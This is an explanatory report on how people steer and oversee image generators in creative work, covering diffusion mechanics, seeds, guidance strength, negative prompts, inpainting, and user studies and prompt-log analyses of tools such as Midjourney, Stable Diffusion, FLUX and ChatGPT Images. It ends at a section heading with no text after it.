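# How people oversee and steer image generators in creative work

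## How image generators work and how people use them

An image generator is a computer program that makes a picture from a prompt, a description in ordinary language that can be as short as "a lighthouse at dusk, watercolour". The picture usually fits the words but often misses what the person had in mind, so people who use these programs for creative work tend to reword the prompt, ask for more versions, repaint part of the picture or finish it by hand. How much say these steps give them over the final image is a question about human control of an AI system. It is unusually easy to study because the person can see the whole output at a glance and immediately try to change it.

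Ball's *AI Image Generation*, a developer's guide that draws on his own experiments, begins the history of image generators in 2014 with generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another tries to spot the fakes. These networks came to produce convincing faces but were hard to steer with text. With OpenAI's DALL-E, in 2021, people could type a sentence and get a picture, though it was small and blurry. DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion followed within a few months of each other in 2022. By November 2026, people were making 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's models alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) had put the figure at more than 3 billion.

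### From noise to picture

Most image generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers take a large collection of captioned images, add varying amounts of random noise to them, and have a neural network estimate the noise from the noisy image and its caption. The estimates improve over many millions of examples. To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise, uses the network and the prompt to estimate what to remove, removes a little, and repeats, typically for a few dozen steps. The broad layout settles in the early steps and the fine texture in the late ones.

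Many diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion, do this work on a compressed version of the image. Engineers call the set of all such compressed versions latent space. Each point in it is a list of numbers that another network, the decoder, turns into pixels. The first Stable Diffusion models represented a 512 by 512 pixel image, which has 786,432 colour values, as 16,384 numbers. This compression is a large part of why the model could run on a gaming PC.

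A text encoder also converts the prompt into numbers, which the denoising network receives at every step. A guidance strength setting determines how strongly the prompt influences the image. The conversion can lose information, and Ball gives lettering as an example. Most models received the prompt in chunks of words, so the encoded prompt didn't record how to spell "chocolate", and signs and labels came out as gibberish. Researchers showed in 2022 that supplying the individual characters fixed much of the problem.

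Put together, and with the other settings held fixed, the whole procedure is a function of two things:

x = f(z, c)

Here z is the starting noise, c is the encoded prompt and x is the finished image. The person writes the prompt, and the software draws z at random or computes it from a number called the seed. The same model with the same prompt, settings and seed gives the same image, apart from small numerical differences between machines. Some versions add fresh noise during generation, but the seed fixes that noise too.

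The formula explains why one prompt has many possible images. "A lighthouse at dusk" doesn't specify where the viewer stands, how rough the sea is, what colour the tower is or whether anyone is on the rocks. Whatever c leaves open depends on z, within the limits of what the training images made likely. A program that accepts 32-bit seeds offers about 4.3 billion starting points for a single prompt. A longer prompt narrows the range of results, but no practical description fixes every pixel.

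It also explains why the seed matters to someone trying to learn what their words do. Suppose an illustrator adds "in fog" to her prompt and gets a much better composition. If the software drew new noise for the second picture, both z and c have changed, and she cannot tell whether the new words or the new noise improved it. If she keeps the seed fixed, only the words differ. The layout then often survives a small change of wording because the starting noise is the same, but one new word can still rearrange the whole picture because c acts at every step.

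### Image models inside chat assistants

Many people now use image generators through a chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini. Ball says the newer models also plan the image the way a chat model plans a sentence. They may not all be diffusion models in the strict sense, but the formula still works if z stands for any randomness in the process.

For the user, the main difference is that the conversation continues. In OpenAI's *Image generation* guide for developers, the company separates two uses: a single image from one prompt, and a conversational exchange in which images go in and come out within the same context. In the second kind the previous picture becomes an input. The second image in a conversation is then

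x₂ = f(z₂, c₂, x₁)

where x₁ is the first image and c₂ the new instruction. A person can write "make the sea rougher" without describing the lighthouse again, because the lighthouse is in x₁. They can also supply material that is hard to put into words. With the September 2026 version of ChatGPT's image tool, OpenAI added a way to draw a rough sketch as a guide and a way to place comments directly on a picture, and it improved the handling of reference photographs.

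The assistant also does some of the work that the person used to do. On a separate page about the image tool, also titled *Image generation*, OpenAI says the tool "automatically optimizes text inputs" and the chat model can decide when and how to generate an image. So c may encode sentences that the person never wrote. ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April 2026, has a Thinking mode that can research the web and plan the layout before any picture appears, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation* (2026).

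This help makes the model harder to control. Ball calls ChatGPT "the easiest way in and the hardest to control", and recommends the API, the interface through which other software calls the model, for anything a person needs to repeat. Even through the API, a person may not be able to control the noise. The table of model parameters in OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* lists the model, quality, size and background, but no seed, so the illustrator in the fog example could not run the clean comparison.

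### The working cycle

Whatever the software, the work tends to follow a cycle. The person makes a request, the model returns a result, and the person inspects it, then either accepts it or starts another round by intervening. OpenAI teaches much the same cycle in its GPT Image 2.5 guide, which tells users to pass the last output back as the next input, request one change, repeat the details that must stay, and compare results before adding more instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* keeps the core of this advice word for word: "Refine one thing at a time and inspect the result."

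It helps to inspect the image after every edit, not just at the end, because an edit can change more than the person asked for. OpenAI promised in its September announcement that each new edit builds on earlier work "without degrading image quality over time". OpenAI is more cautious in its guide for the same generation of models. It warns that repeated edits can still alter details the user meant to keep, and it advises anyone who needs a region to stay identical pixel for pixel to paste the approved edit into the original image. The guide is the better evidence, since OpenAI wrote it for developers who would soon find out if it were wrong.

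In the cycle described above, the person waits for the model to finish, and then the model is idle while the person looks at the result. *LACE* (Huang, Ning and Cheng, 2025) presents an alternative, a system inside Adobe Photoshop that can keep generating suggestions in the background while the artist edits. The artist adds useful suggestions as separate layers, so nothing overwrites earlier work, and the system uses the altered canvas for its next round of suggestions.

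Twenty-one volunteers aged 20 to 27 tried three ways of working, for up to 15 minutes each. In the first, every prompt produced a fresh image. In the second, each image built on the one before. The third was the full system, which added background suggestions and the option of taking turns. Participants rated the full system higher than the other two for usability and for their sense of owning the result, but their preferences varied with the task. For a pixel-art cityscape, they had no clear picture in mind, so they preferred taking turns and let the model produce a starting point. For a scene of a man and a dog in a gallery, and for an abstract composition about joy, they had a clearer idea and preferred the full system.

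The study is small, and its design cannot separate the effect of working in parallel from the effects of everything else in the third condition. One participant credited the Photoshop layers, which let them keep the parts they liked from several images. Huang and colleagues also contradict themselves about timing. They assign turn-taking to late, precise work when they describe the system, but to early idea-finding in their conclusion. Their finding about tasks is more believable: how people want to divide the work with the model depends on how much they already know about the picture they want.

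### Intervention, steering, oversight and control

People use these four words loosely, and often as if they meant the same thing.

An intervention is any act by which a person changes, rejects, selects or replaces what the model produces. For example, an illustrator who asks for four images of a lighthouse and discards three has intervened, even if she hasn't edited any of them.

Steering is a series of interventions meant to bring the image closer to what the person wants. A person making a book cover might ask for a lower viewpoint, then a rougher sea, then repaint a lamp by hand, comparing each result with the cover she has in mind. Someone who keeps generating images just to see what turns up is intervening but hardly steering. Steering can also fail, and the steerability gap is the loss that arises when a person does not reach the best image the model can make.

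Oversight means watching a system's outputs with the ability to correct or stop them. The publisher's art director wrote none of the prompts, but she oversees the image generator by checking the covers before they go to print, and she holds one back because the tower has two lamp rooms. It would not be oversight if she saw the files only after printing, or if she could stop the print run but never opened them.

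Control is the extent to which a person's decisions determine what the image looks like. A rough test is to ask what would have happened if the person had decided otherwise. The illustrator controls the lamp because she asked for a lit one and got it, and would have got a dark one if she had asked for that. The gull beside the tower came from the noise, not from anything she wrote. People disagree about whether she gains some control over the gull by choosing to keep it. A person can therefore have close control over one feature of a picture and almost no control over another.

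Control also matters in American copyright law. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that copyright does not protect material where there is "insufficient human control over the expressive elements", and that prompts alone do not provide enough control with the technology then generally available. Having this kind of control is different from feeling in control. The ownership ratings in the LACE study record how participants felt about their pictures, and a person can feel like the maker of an image whose main features came from the seed.

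### Models in use in late 2026

OpenAI released its current model, Images 2.6, on November 4, 2026 in ChatGPT, its coding product Codex and its API. Developers can choose GPT-Image-2.6 Flare for speed or GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst for detail and precise edits. At the low quality setting, Flare can return an image in as little as six seconds, so a person can repeat the cycle several times a minute.

Google's Nano Banana models generate and edit images and are built on the company's Gemini models (Google DeepMind, *Nano Banana*). Google released the first model in August 2025, Nano Banana Pro that November, and Nano Banana 2 in February 2026 (Raisinghani, 2026, *Nano Banana 2*). It has since moved its image app, Google Pics, to Nano Banana 2.1, in a rollout that began on November 16 (Gangwar, 2026, *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text*).

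Black Forest Labs, founded by former Stable Diffusion researchers, says users of its *FLUX 3 Image* model can lay out a picture by drawing boxes for its elements, then edit the finished image one box at a time. It says everything outside the box stays exactly where it was. The generators described here are only the best documented of many. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* also compares its model with Seedream 5.0 Lite and Grok Imagine Image Pro, and Ball counts over 60 image models from a dozen companies on OpenRouter, a service that resells access to AI models.

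Image generators change faster than the research on how people work with them. Many of the experiments relevant to human control used models from 2022 to 2024, and the models have changed a good deal since. In Google's model card, the original Nano Banana scores 942 on overall preference and the version from six months later scores 1,073. If these are Elo ratings, as their form suggests, people would prefer the newer model's picture about 68 times in 100. Google ran these tests itself. The gap between the newer model and one from 2022 must be larger still.

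Some older findings are therefore out of date, and a rate of failed edits from 2023 can't be used to estimate today's rate. According to Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026), generators used to have trouble keeping people and pets looking like themselves, and their editing tools were limited. If participants in an experiment from those years failed to fix a face, the result may reflect the model's limits more than the participants' ability.

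Other findings depend less on the model. A short prompt still leaves most of a picture unspecified, and a person still has to look at the result to notice a mistake. Findings about how people choose, what they overlook and when they stop are more likely to hold, although a faster or more accurate model could change those habits too. Researchers cannot always repeat the original study to check. OpenAI switched off DALL-E in its API in May 2026, and Ball says companies retire older models every few months. Researchers can still rerun a study that used Stable Diffusion, because anyone can download it, but nobody outside OpenAI can repeat a DALL-E experiment on the same model.

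## The points at which a person can intervene

A person can intervene before the model draws anything, in the request, while the picture forms, and after it appears. In terms of x = f(z, c), they can change the encoded prompt c or the noise z, add another input, alter the model f, or work directly on the finished image x.

Suppose a designer, Ines, is making a poster for a bicycle club's night ride. She wants a fox on a bicycle in the lower left, a wet street under lamps, the look of her own linocuts, and a dark, empty sky at the top for the title. She could intervene at every point below, though people rely on some far more than others.

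### Before the model draws

Ines has a photograph of the club's old delivery bicycle. If she uploads it, the network receives it along with the prompt, and the calculation becomes x = f(z, c, r), where r is the reference image. The photograph supplies details she would struggle to describe, such as the curve of the handlebars. It doesn't show which details matter, so she has to write that she wants the bicycle and not the garage behind it. Cloudflare's *FLUX.2 [flex]*, a page for developers, gives a limit of eight reference images for that model. The limit for the newer FLUX 3 Image is ten, according to Runware, which resells access to image models.

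Style is harder to borrow than an object because it runs through the whole picture. *From Style Replication to Style Exploration* (Wang, Lin and colleagues) describes a system that breaks a reference artwork into elements such as linework, palette and emotional tone. The artist picks some of them, and the system returns four variations with a note on what changed in each. Sixteen professional artists compared it with a plain style-transfer tool that used the same image model. They rated their agency, meaning their sense of control over the result, 0.875 points higher on a seven-point scale with the new system. It also gave simulated comments from fans and critics, so the selectable elements may not explain the whole difference. Three artists said the analysis alone gave them plenty to work with, and one of them saw no need for the generated pictures.

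A person can use a sketch to set outlines and positions. ControlNet and T2I-Adapter, two methods for steering models such as Stable Diffusion, accept edges, scribbles or a stick-figure pose. An added network processes the drawing and adjusts the denoising network's internal values, so the drawing can influence the image from the early steps, when the layout forms. Ines could photograph a friend cycling round a bend, extract the pose, and have the fox lean at the same angle. The pose doesn't determine the fur, the street or the light.

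Zhao, Rees and colleagues (2026), in *Less Redraw, More Explore*, tested two ways of helping people with the sketch itself. With AutoSketch, a person draws part of a scene and presses a button, and the system adds one object. The person can undo the addition. BackSketch turns the finished picture into four line drawings, from rough to detailed, and the person can edit any of them and use it for the next picture. Thirty people, few of whom drew regularly, used both systems and a plain sketch-to-image tool for four minutes of drawing time each. They rated the ease of exploring ideas at 5.67 out of 7 with AutoSketch, 5.50 with BackSketch and 4.77 with the plain tool. They were about equally satisfied with the pictures from all three.

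The researchers made 30 such comparisons without correcting for the number, and none would remain statistically significant after a strict correction, so the evidence for a gain in exploration is only suggestive. The logs show more directly how people used the help. Participants asked AutoSketch for an average of 1.9 additions per idea and pressed undo 0.7 times, so they discarded more than a third. A sketch also gives little information about what its lines represent. One participant drew an ice cream with a flake in it and kept getting an apple with a stalk.

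Ines can also give the layout in numbers. FLUX 3 Image accepts a table in the prompt that assigns each element a box, with positions on a scale from 0 to 1,000. She might place the fox between 80 and 480 across and between 520 and 940 down. On a poster 2,000 pixels wide, one unit across is two pixels, so she can set the sides of the box in two-pixel steps, but the fox may not fill it exactly.

The most laborious preparation is fine-tuning, which changes f by continuing the model's training on a small set of pictures. DreamBooth, a method from 2023, adjusts the network with a few images of one subject. Textual Inversion, from 2022, leaves the network unchanged and learns a new "word" for the subject, a set of numbers that the model can use like any other word in a prompt. Ines could fine-tune a model on thirty of her linocuts and then get something like her own line and ink texture from any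 prompt. Although she chooses the prints, she can't choose which of their features the model learns, so if they all have a white border, the poster will probably have one too.

### At the request

Ines writes "a fox riding a bicycle down a wet street at night, linocut, empty dark sky above". The prompt controls the subject well but its position poorly. Her wording may also change before it reaches the model. FLUX.2 [flex] expands short prompts by default, although Cloudflare documents a setting that turns this off.

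Many models also let her set the guidance strength, w. At each step the network estimates the noise twice, with the prompt and without it, and the software combines the estimates:

e = e(x, no prompt) + w[e(x, prompt) − e(x, no prompt)]

In this formula x is the unfinished, noisy image at that step. The difference in the brackets is the prompt's contribution, and w multiplies it. Each estimate is a long list of numbers. Suppose that at one position the network gives 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it. The result is:

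- w = 0: 0.20, so the prompt has no effect
- w = 1: 0.30, the ordinary estimate with the prompt
- w = 5: 0.70
- w = 10: 1.20

When the guidance scale is above 1, the software goes further in the prompt's direction than the network's own estimate. This exaggerates whatever distinguishes pictures of a fox on a bicycle from pictures in general.

Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced the method in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. They trained a single network to make both estimates by withholding the label from some training examples at random. Their w is one less than the w used here. They found that stronger guidance improves individual images but makes the set of images less varied. In a toy example with three classes of points, stronger guidance moved the classes apart and squeezed most of each class's points into a smaller area. *Generative Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes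 the same trade-off between variety and fit to the prompt.

With w at 2, some of the foxes for the poster might look like dogs, and others might walk beside the bicycle. At 8, nearly every picture might show an unmistakable fox in the saddle, but in much the same pose and with harsher colours. Cloudflare lists a range of 1.5 to 10 for FLUX.2 [flex] and warns that higher values follow the prompt "at the cost of realism". Raising w won't move the fox to the lower left, because the prompt doesn't mention that position. Ines also can't use w to strengthen "empty dark sky" alone, because it multiplies the effect of the whole prompt.

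Her pictures keep including parked cars. A negative prompt, "cars", takes the place of "no prompt" in the formula:

e = e(x, negative prompt) + w[e(x, prompt) − e(x, negative prompt)]

When w is 5, this equals five times the estimate for her prompt minus four times the estimate for "cars". When w is 1, the negative prompt has no effect.

A negative prompt can remove an object only once that object has started to form in the image. Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, tracked which part of the image each word acted on in Stable Diffusion 2, over 30 steps. In one example, "glasses" in the ordinary prompt settled on a woman's face within the first four steps, while "glasses" in the negative prompt took until the eighth. On average, negative nouns had their strongest effect around step 5. If the negative prompt took effect too late, the object was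 nearly complete and stayed in the picture. Applying it too early could add the object instead. When the researchers used "glasses" as a negative prompt for the first three steps only, glasses appeared in a picture that otherwise had none. They recommend starting the negative prompt partway through, but people using a negative-prompt box usually can't set the timing.

Many fast models have lost this control. Standard guidance runs the network twice per step, so developers often train a quicker model to reproduce the guided result directly, with w built in. *PP-CFG* (He, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models typically lose both the adjustable w and the negative prompt. The paper's method keeps both in a model that needs eight steps instead of 50, and this model removed unwanted objects more often than the slower original.

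Products therefore differ in whether they support negative prompts. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, covers them in its guide to image prompting. Black Forest Labs' *Does FLUX.2 support Negative Prompting?*, from June 2026, says the model does not support them and tells users to describe what they want instead. Writing "no cars" in the ordinary prompt is a poor substitute. Black Forest Labs warns that "a person without glasses" often produces glasses, because the word itself makes the model more likely to include them. Ines would do better with "a deserted street".

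### While the picture forms

*Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) reports that the seed affects where objects appear, how large they are and how deep the scene looks. Some seeds consistently gave greyscale pictures or large areas of sky. These effects are so regular that a classifier could identify the seed from the picture with over 99.9% accuracy. *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) reports that some seeds give clearly more accurate object counts and positions.

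Ines could therefore look for a seed that tends to leave a large sky, although seeds are more useful for repeating a picture than for getting a particular composition. She would have to find the seed by trial and error, because she can't predict a composition from a number like 48,213, and it might not work with another model.

Asking for more candidates is the simplest way to deal with this randomness. Suppose one picture in five has the fox in the right place and a clear sky. With four candidates, she has a 59% chance of getting at least one such picture, and with twelve she has a 93% chance. If she also insists on amber lamps, which appear in a quarter of the pictures, only one in 20 meets all her conditions, and her chance with twelve candidates falls to 46%. Each added requirement lowers the chance of getting a suitable picture, so this method suits composition better than detail.

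She can also replace pure noise with a picture of her own. She pastes together a rough collage with a fox, a bicycle and a black sky, and the software mixes it with noise:

start = a × collage + s × noise, where a² + s² = 1

The network then runs only the remaining steps. If a is 0.9, s is about 0.44, and most of the collage survives while the model redraws surfaces and edges. If a is 0.3, s is about 0.95, and little more than the collage's broad areas of light and dark remain, so the model can move the street. The noise setting applies to the whole picture, so Ines can't use it alone to keep the fox and let the background change.

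LACE, the Photoshop system described earlier, has a similar control, which Huang and colleagues call the influence weight. At 0, the artist's canvas has no effect on the suggestions, and at 1, the suggestions reflect it.

### After the picture appears

Ines now has twelve pictures. She discards one in which the bicycle has three wheels, and keeps the seventh. Choosing one picture out of four conveys as much information as two yes-or-no answers, whereas drawing a box, with each of its four edges placed on a 1,000-point scale, conveys as much as nearly 40. Rejecting all twelve pictures would convey even less than choosing one, because the generator will draw the next batch from the same probabilities unless she changes something. Choosing a picture does, however, let her respond to qualities she could not have specified, such as the fox's slightly guilty expression. Researchers have also tested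 choosing among suggested variations as a way of steering.

The front wheel of the seventh picture is crooked, so she uses inpainting. She marks the wheel and writes "a round spoked wheel". At each step, the network redraws the marked region and the software puts the original picture, with matching noise, back everywhere else, so the new wheel has to fit its surroundings. The mark controls precisely where the picture changes, but what appears there still depends on the prompt and seed. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* found that some seeds tend to insert lettering when a person asks the model to remove an object.

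A mask's boundary is less precise than it looks. In the first Stable Diffusion models, each position in the compressed image covered a block of eight by eight pixels, so a mask could not follow a detail as thin as a spoke. Decoding the result can also slightly change pixels outside the mask. Pasting the new region into the original image, as OpenAI advises, prevents this.

Instruction editing is quicker because the user only writes a request, such as "make the lamps amber", without marking the area to change. The model then has to work out from the sentence which pixels belong to the lamps and whether their reflections on a wet road should change too. It may also change things the user meant to keep, and the damage can build up over repeated edits.

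She doesn't need a generative model for some changes. A brightness slider darkens the sky by a fixed calculation on the existing pixels, and moving it back undoes the change. Layers keep the fox, the street and the title separate, so she can replace one without touching the others. She sets the title herself in the club's typeface and cleans up the fox's paw with a brush. Finishing by hand keeps these details under her control, but it takes time and skill.

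LACE combines layers with generation. Huang and colleagues report that 15 of the 21 participants preferred the full system, which allows parallel work, to the two turn-taking workflows. Participants felt a stronger sense of owning the result with the full system than with the workflow that started afresh each time (effect size r = 0.64) or the one that built on earlier images (r = 0.66). They also rated the full system as more usable than either (r = 0.56 and 0.73, respectively). By convention, an r above 0.5 is a large effect.

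Participants preferred the full system even when its pictures were weaker, and they spent more effort with it. But it was also the only workflow that used the artist's canvas as an input. The other two worked from text, so people may just have liked being able to show the system a picture. The differences between tasks are even weaker evidence, because each participant did only one of the three tasks, leaving about seven people per task.

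### What each point offers and costs

The person's time usually matters more than the price of the pictures. RunComfy, another reseller, charges $0.055 for a small (1K) picture from FLUX 3 Image, $0.12 for a medium one (2K) and $0.68 for a large one (4K). Twelve small candidates for the poster would cost $0.66, slightly less than one large picture. The times below are rough estimates for someone who knows the tools.

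| Point | What the person supplies | Precision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference image | A picture and its purpose | Good for an object's appearance; other features may come along | Minutes to find or take it |
| Sketch or pose | Lines or a stick figure | Good for outline and position; none for colour | Minutes of drawing |
| Layout boxes | Coordinates for each element | Fine for position; pose stays open | A minute or two |
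| Fine-tuning | A set of one's own pictures | Good for general style; none for layout | Hours |
| Prompt | Words | Good for subject; poor for position and shape | Seconds |
| Guidance strength | One number | Acts on the whole prompt at once | Seconds, and some variety |
| Negative prompt | Words for what to avoid | Uneven, and many models don't accept one | Seconds |
| Seed | One number | Can repeat a picture exactly; can't aim at a new one | Seconds, or a long search |
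| More candidates | A number of pictures | Depends on chance | Cents, and time to look |
| Partly noised image | A picture and a noise level | Keeps the layout if the noise is low | Minutes to make the picture |
| Selection | A choice | Limited to what appeared | Seconds per picture |
| Inpainting | A marked region and words | High for where; as loose as a prompt for what | About a minute per region |
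| Instruction editing | A sentence | Moderate; other parts may change | Seconds |
| Sliders | A value | Exact for brightness, contrast and colour | Seconds |
| Layers and hand finishing | The person's own work | Exact | Minutes to hours, and skill |
| Rejection | A refusal | None, unless the next request differs | The work so far |

### Editable plans and persistent sliders

Two systems from autumn 2026 let a person intervene at points that ordinary generators lack. *RECOMPOSER* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) puts an editable plan between the request and the picture. A language model turns the prompt into elements such as subject, composition, palette and typography, and generates questions about anything the prompt left unclear. Each element has its own editor. Ines could drag the fox to the lower left, pick the night colours from swatches, and upload a linocut for the style. She could also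 set each element's influence to "none", "guide", "strong" or "locked", which seems to give her control over single elements that she can't get from guidance strength.

Unlike guidance, the dial works through the prompt. The software combines each setting with the descriptions and preview images in one long prompt and sends it to the image model. "Locked" is therefore a firmly worded request to keep an element unchanged, and nothing in the computation enforces it.

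Eight professionals spent about an hour making a picture for their own work, partly with reComposer and partly with a chat interface. They made an average of 11.4 edits with reComposer and 4.8 in the chat. Seven used reComposer's influence dial, and six wanted reComposer for their jobs. Li and colleagues interpret the extra edits as a sign of engagement, which fits what participants told them, but a clumsy tool can also force people to edit more. The participants also worked for the same organisation as the researchers, which may have made their feedback kinder.

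The researchers then ran the system without a person, accepting every decision in the automatic plan. On one benchmark it scored almost the same as sending the prompt straight to the image model (0.884 against 0.883). On another it scored lower (56.9 out of 100 against 60.2), often because placeholder text from the previews ended up in the final picture. The plan didn't improve the pictures by itself, so any benefit would have to come from people changing it.

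*From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (Amin, Dutoit and colleagues, 2026) describes Atelier, an editor with sliders that a model chooses for each picture. A person types a goal such as "make the leaves pop", and a language model picks suitable operations from a fixed list and sets their starting values. The sliders stay on the canvas for later use. One slider can move several settings together. For example, raising "Leaf contrast" by 28 points adds 29 points of contrast, lifts the whites by 33 and lowers the blacks by 32. The person can also open the slider and change each value separately. These are ordinary photo adjustments, so unlike reComposer's dial, they do exactly what their numbers indicate. Ines could use them to make the wet street shine, but not to turn the fox's head.

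Twelve people with intermediate or professional editing skills each edited one photograph with these sliders and another in the same editor without them. Both versions included inpainting. Eleven preferred the version with the sliders, and none preferred the other. Participants rated the slider version higher for exploring ideas. On average, they accepted only 35% of the proposals unchanged. They took about the same time in both versions but made 26 parameter changes a minute with the sliders and 11 without. Some of that increase may come from the combined sliders, since a single movement can change several parameters.

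Yet participants felt less in control with the sliders than without them, even though every manual control was still available. When asked to compare the versions directly, six felt more in control without the sliders, three with them, and three saw no difference. In the interviews, participants described being drawn towards whatever the system proposed, and they often couldn't tell why it had chosen those controls and values. A person can adjust a proposal precisely without having chosen what to adjust. One participant wanted to be able to switch the suggestions off completely, because even a glimpse of one could shape what they did next.

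## What people change in practice, and their reasons

Researchers know more about how people change their prompts than about any other kind of intervention. In 2022 and early 2023, many people used Midjourney and Stable Diffusion through public channels on Discord, a chat service, so anyone could collect the prompts they typed. These logs are now dated, and they leave out any edits people later made in Photoshop. Evidence about those edits, and about people's reasons, comes from interviews and from close observation of a few professionals.

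### Prompt logs from 2022 and 2023

Xie, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems*, compared three collections: 145,074 Midjourney prompts from four weeks in the summer of 2022, 2.2 million Stable Diffusion prompts from DiffusionDB, and 34,190 prompts with ratings of the resulting images. They treated a user's prompts as one session if no more than 30 minutes passed between one and the next. The median session had four prompts on Midjourney and five in DiffusionDB, compared with one query in a web search session. The median change from one prompt to the next was three terms on Midjourney and five in DiffusionDB.

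The researchers took pairs of prompts that differed by a single term and listed the 60 most frequent swaps. They judged 33 of these to be exploratory, such as "man" to "woman", "red" to "blue", and "cat" to "dog". People who made these swaps probably weren't correcting a mistake in the image. Other swaps narrowed the request or corrected the spelling. Some people resubmitted a prompt without changing it, including one user who did so with the same prompt 1,010 times, presumably to see what different noise would produce. The list can't show what share of all changes were exploratory, because it includes only the most common swaps.

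Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2023), in *Human Learning by Model Feedback*, collected prompts from a Midjourney channel for newcomers over five weeks in early 2023. They grouped the prompts into threads by scene instead of by time. Two successive prompts from one user belonged to the same thread if they shared more than 30% of their combined words, or if one contained the other. This produced 107,051 threads, averaging 1.58 prompts each.

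Xie and colleagues found longer sessions, but they counted all the prompts in a sitting, whereas this study counted the prompts for each picture, which it treats as a thread. Someone who asks for a dragon, a castle and a birthday card within half an hour has one session and three threads. People typed many prompts in a sitting, but most of the newcomers tried a given picture once or twice before moving on.

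Midjourney answered each prompt with four small pictures, and the user could request a larger version of any of them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took this request, called upscaling, as a sign of satisfaction. People upscaled a picture from only a quarter of the prompts, so they passed over a whole batch more often than they chose from it. Upscaling is an imperfect sign, though. Some users may have been content with the small version, and others upscaled a picture because it was comically bad.

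### Why Midjourney prompts grew longer

Prompts that led to an upscaled picture averaged 16.7 words, compared with 14.8 for the others. In the 645 threads with at least ten prompts, prompts also became longer and grammatically more complex as the thread went on. They repeated more words and contained a larger share of what the researchers call magic words, such as "8K", "beautiful" and "highly detailed", which add no content to the scene.

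There are two explanations for this. Suppose Ines, the designer with the night-ride poster, writes "a fox on a bicycle at night" and gets a fox on a moonlit country lane. She may realise from the picture that she never mentioned a street, and add "wet street, lamps". Or she may add "highly detailed, 8K" because she has noticed that her pictures look better with those words. In that case, her idea of the poster hasn't changed, but she has learned which wording works better with the model.

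Don-Yehiya and colleagues found evidence for both. People seemed to be filling in missing detail when they wrote longer prompts with more complex sentences, and adapting to the model when they added magic words and repetition. Later prompts were also more predictable to GPT-2, a language model, but this is weaker evidence of adaptation because longer texts tend to be more predictable. If people were mainly making their descriptions more exact, upscaled prompts might have used more concrete words than the others, but they did not.

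The logs don't show how much each explanation contributes, partly because the same phrase can fit both. "Highly detailed" may be a habit copied from other users or a sincere request for detail. The difference matters for control because adding missing detail makes the prompt a fuller statement of what the person wants, while adding magic words can improve the picture but make the prompt a less natural description of it. The researchers therefore warn against training new models on such prompts without care, since this could reinforce wording that people adopted only to suit an old model.

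The effects were small. A classifier that saw only the prompt could tell whether the user had upscaled a picture 58.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The trends within threads also come from the most persistent 0.6%, who may not resemble the many people who tried once and left.

People may learn wording from each other as well as from the model. *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) covers more than six million prompts from seven months on CivitAI, a site where people share image models and pictures. As participation grew, the language of the prompts became more similar.

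### Whether the rewording helped

In the rated collection, Xie and colleagues found that longer prompts tended to get higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.197. Length accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings. They compared different prompts, so the result doesn't show that lengthening a particular prompt improves the picture.

Zhan, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *Capability-aware Prompt Reformulation Learning for Text-to-Image Generation*, tested rewording more directly by comparing images from the first and last prompts of about 30,000 DiffusionDB sessions. One automatic scoring model predicted how satisfied a user would be, and another rated visual appeal alone. Most users improved their scores only a little, and poor first prompts rarely turned into good ones. The differences between users were much larger, with some people's first prompts scoring well above other people's last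 ones.

The researchers attribute this to poor feedback. People searching the web can borrow words from the results for their next query, but a generated picture gives them no words to borrow. Someone may see that a portrait looks flat without knowing that "rim lighting" might help.

Their method probably understates what users gained. It treats the first prompt as the person's intention, so someone who asked for a cat and then decided on a dog could get a low score for the picture they wanted. The last prompt also may not have produced the picture they kept. In *PromptMap*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) watched six frequent users of image generators, four of them professional artists, explore ideas for 25 minutes each. These users often started with a vague goal and went back to earlier attempts when later ones failed.

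The rewordings also contained some useful knowledge. Zhan and colleagues trained a language model on all of them and had it rewrite new prompts. This raised predicted satisfaction slightly for anime pictures and paintings, but not for concept art.

In June 2022, Oppenlaender, Linder and Silvennoinen showed 50 people from a crowdsourcing site the images generated from three prompts each person had written, and asked them to improve the prompts (*Prompting AI Art*, 2023). Four in five participants had little or no experience of image generators. The seed stayed the same, so only the wording differed. The researchers judged the results themselves instead of using scoring models, and rated a third of the new image sets better, about half the same and 15% worse.

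Participants mostly changed adjectives. One, for example, changed "flowers in winter" to "purple flowers in winter". If that person wanted purple flowers and got them, the change succeeded even if the judges saw no gain in quality. These studies suggest that rewording did little to improve a picture's general quality. They provide less evidence on whether it brought the picture closer to what the person wanted, which is easier to measure in an experiment with a set target image.

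### Editing in a conversation

*What to Edit Next* (2026) analyses 100,000 pairs of successive requests from image-generation conversations. In 80.1% of the pairs, the second request depended on the image the person had just seen. At least 23.9% of all follow-up requests targeted a specific object in that image, and only 3.8% were edits that could apply to any picture.

A program sorted the requests using fixed word lists and patterns. It counted a request as dependent on the image if it introduced concrete content that was missing from the previous request and needed the image to make sense. A request to add a boat could therefore count toward the 80.1% even if the person had planned to add it before seeing the first picture. The 23.9% is more reliable, and probably too low, because the program left out ambiguous references.

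People who edit in a conversation can refer to the picture, so they need less vocabulary than the Stable Diffusion users of 2022, who often had to guess which words would produce a better version. The figures don't show how often such edits worked or why people wanted them.

### Five years with 17 painters

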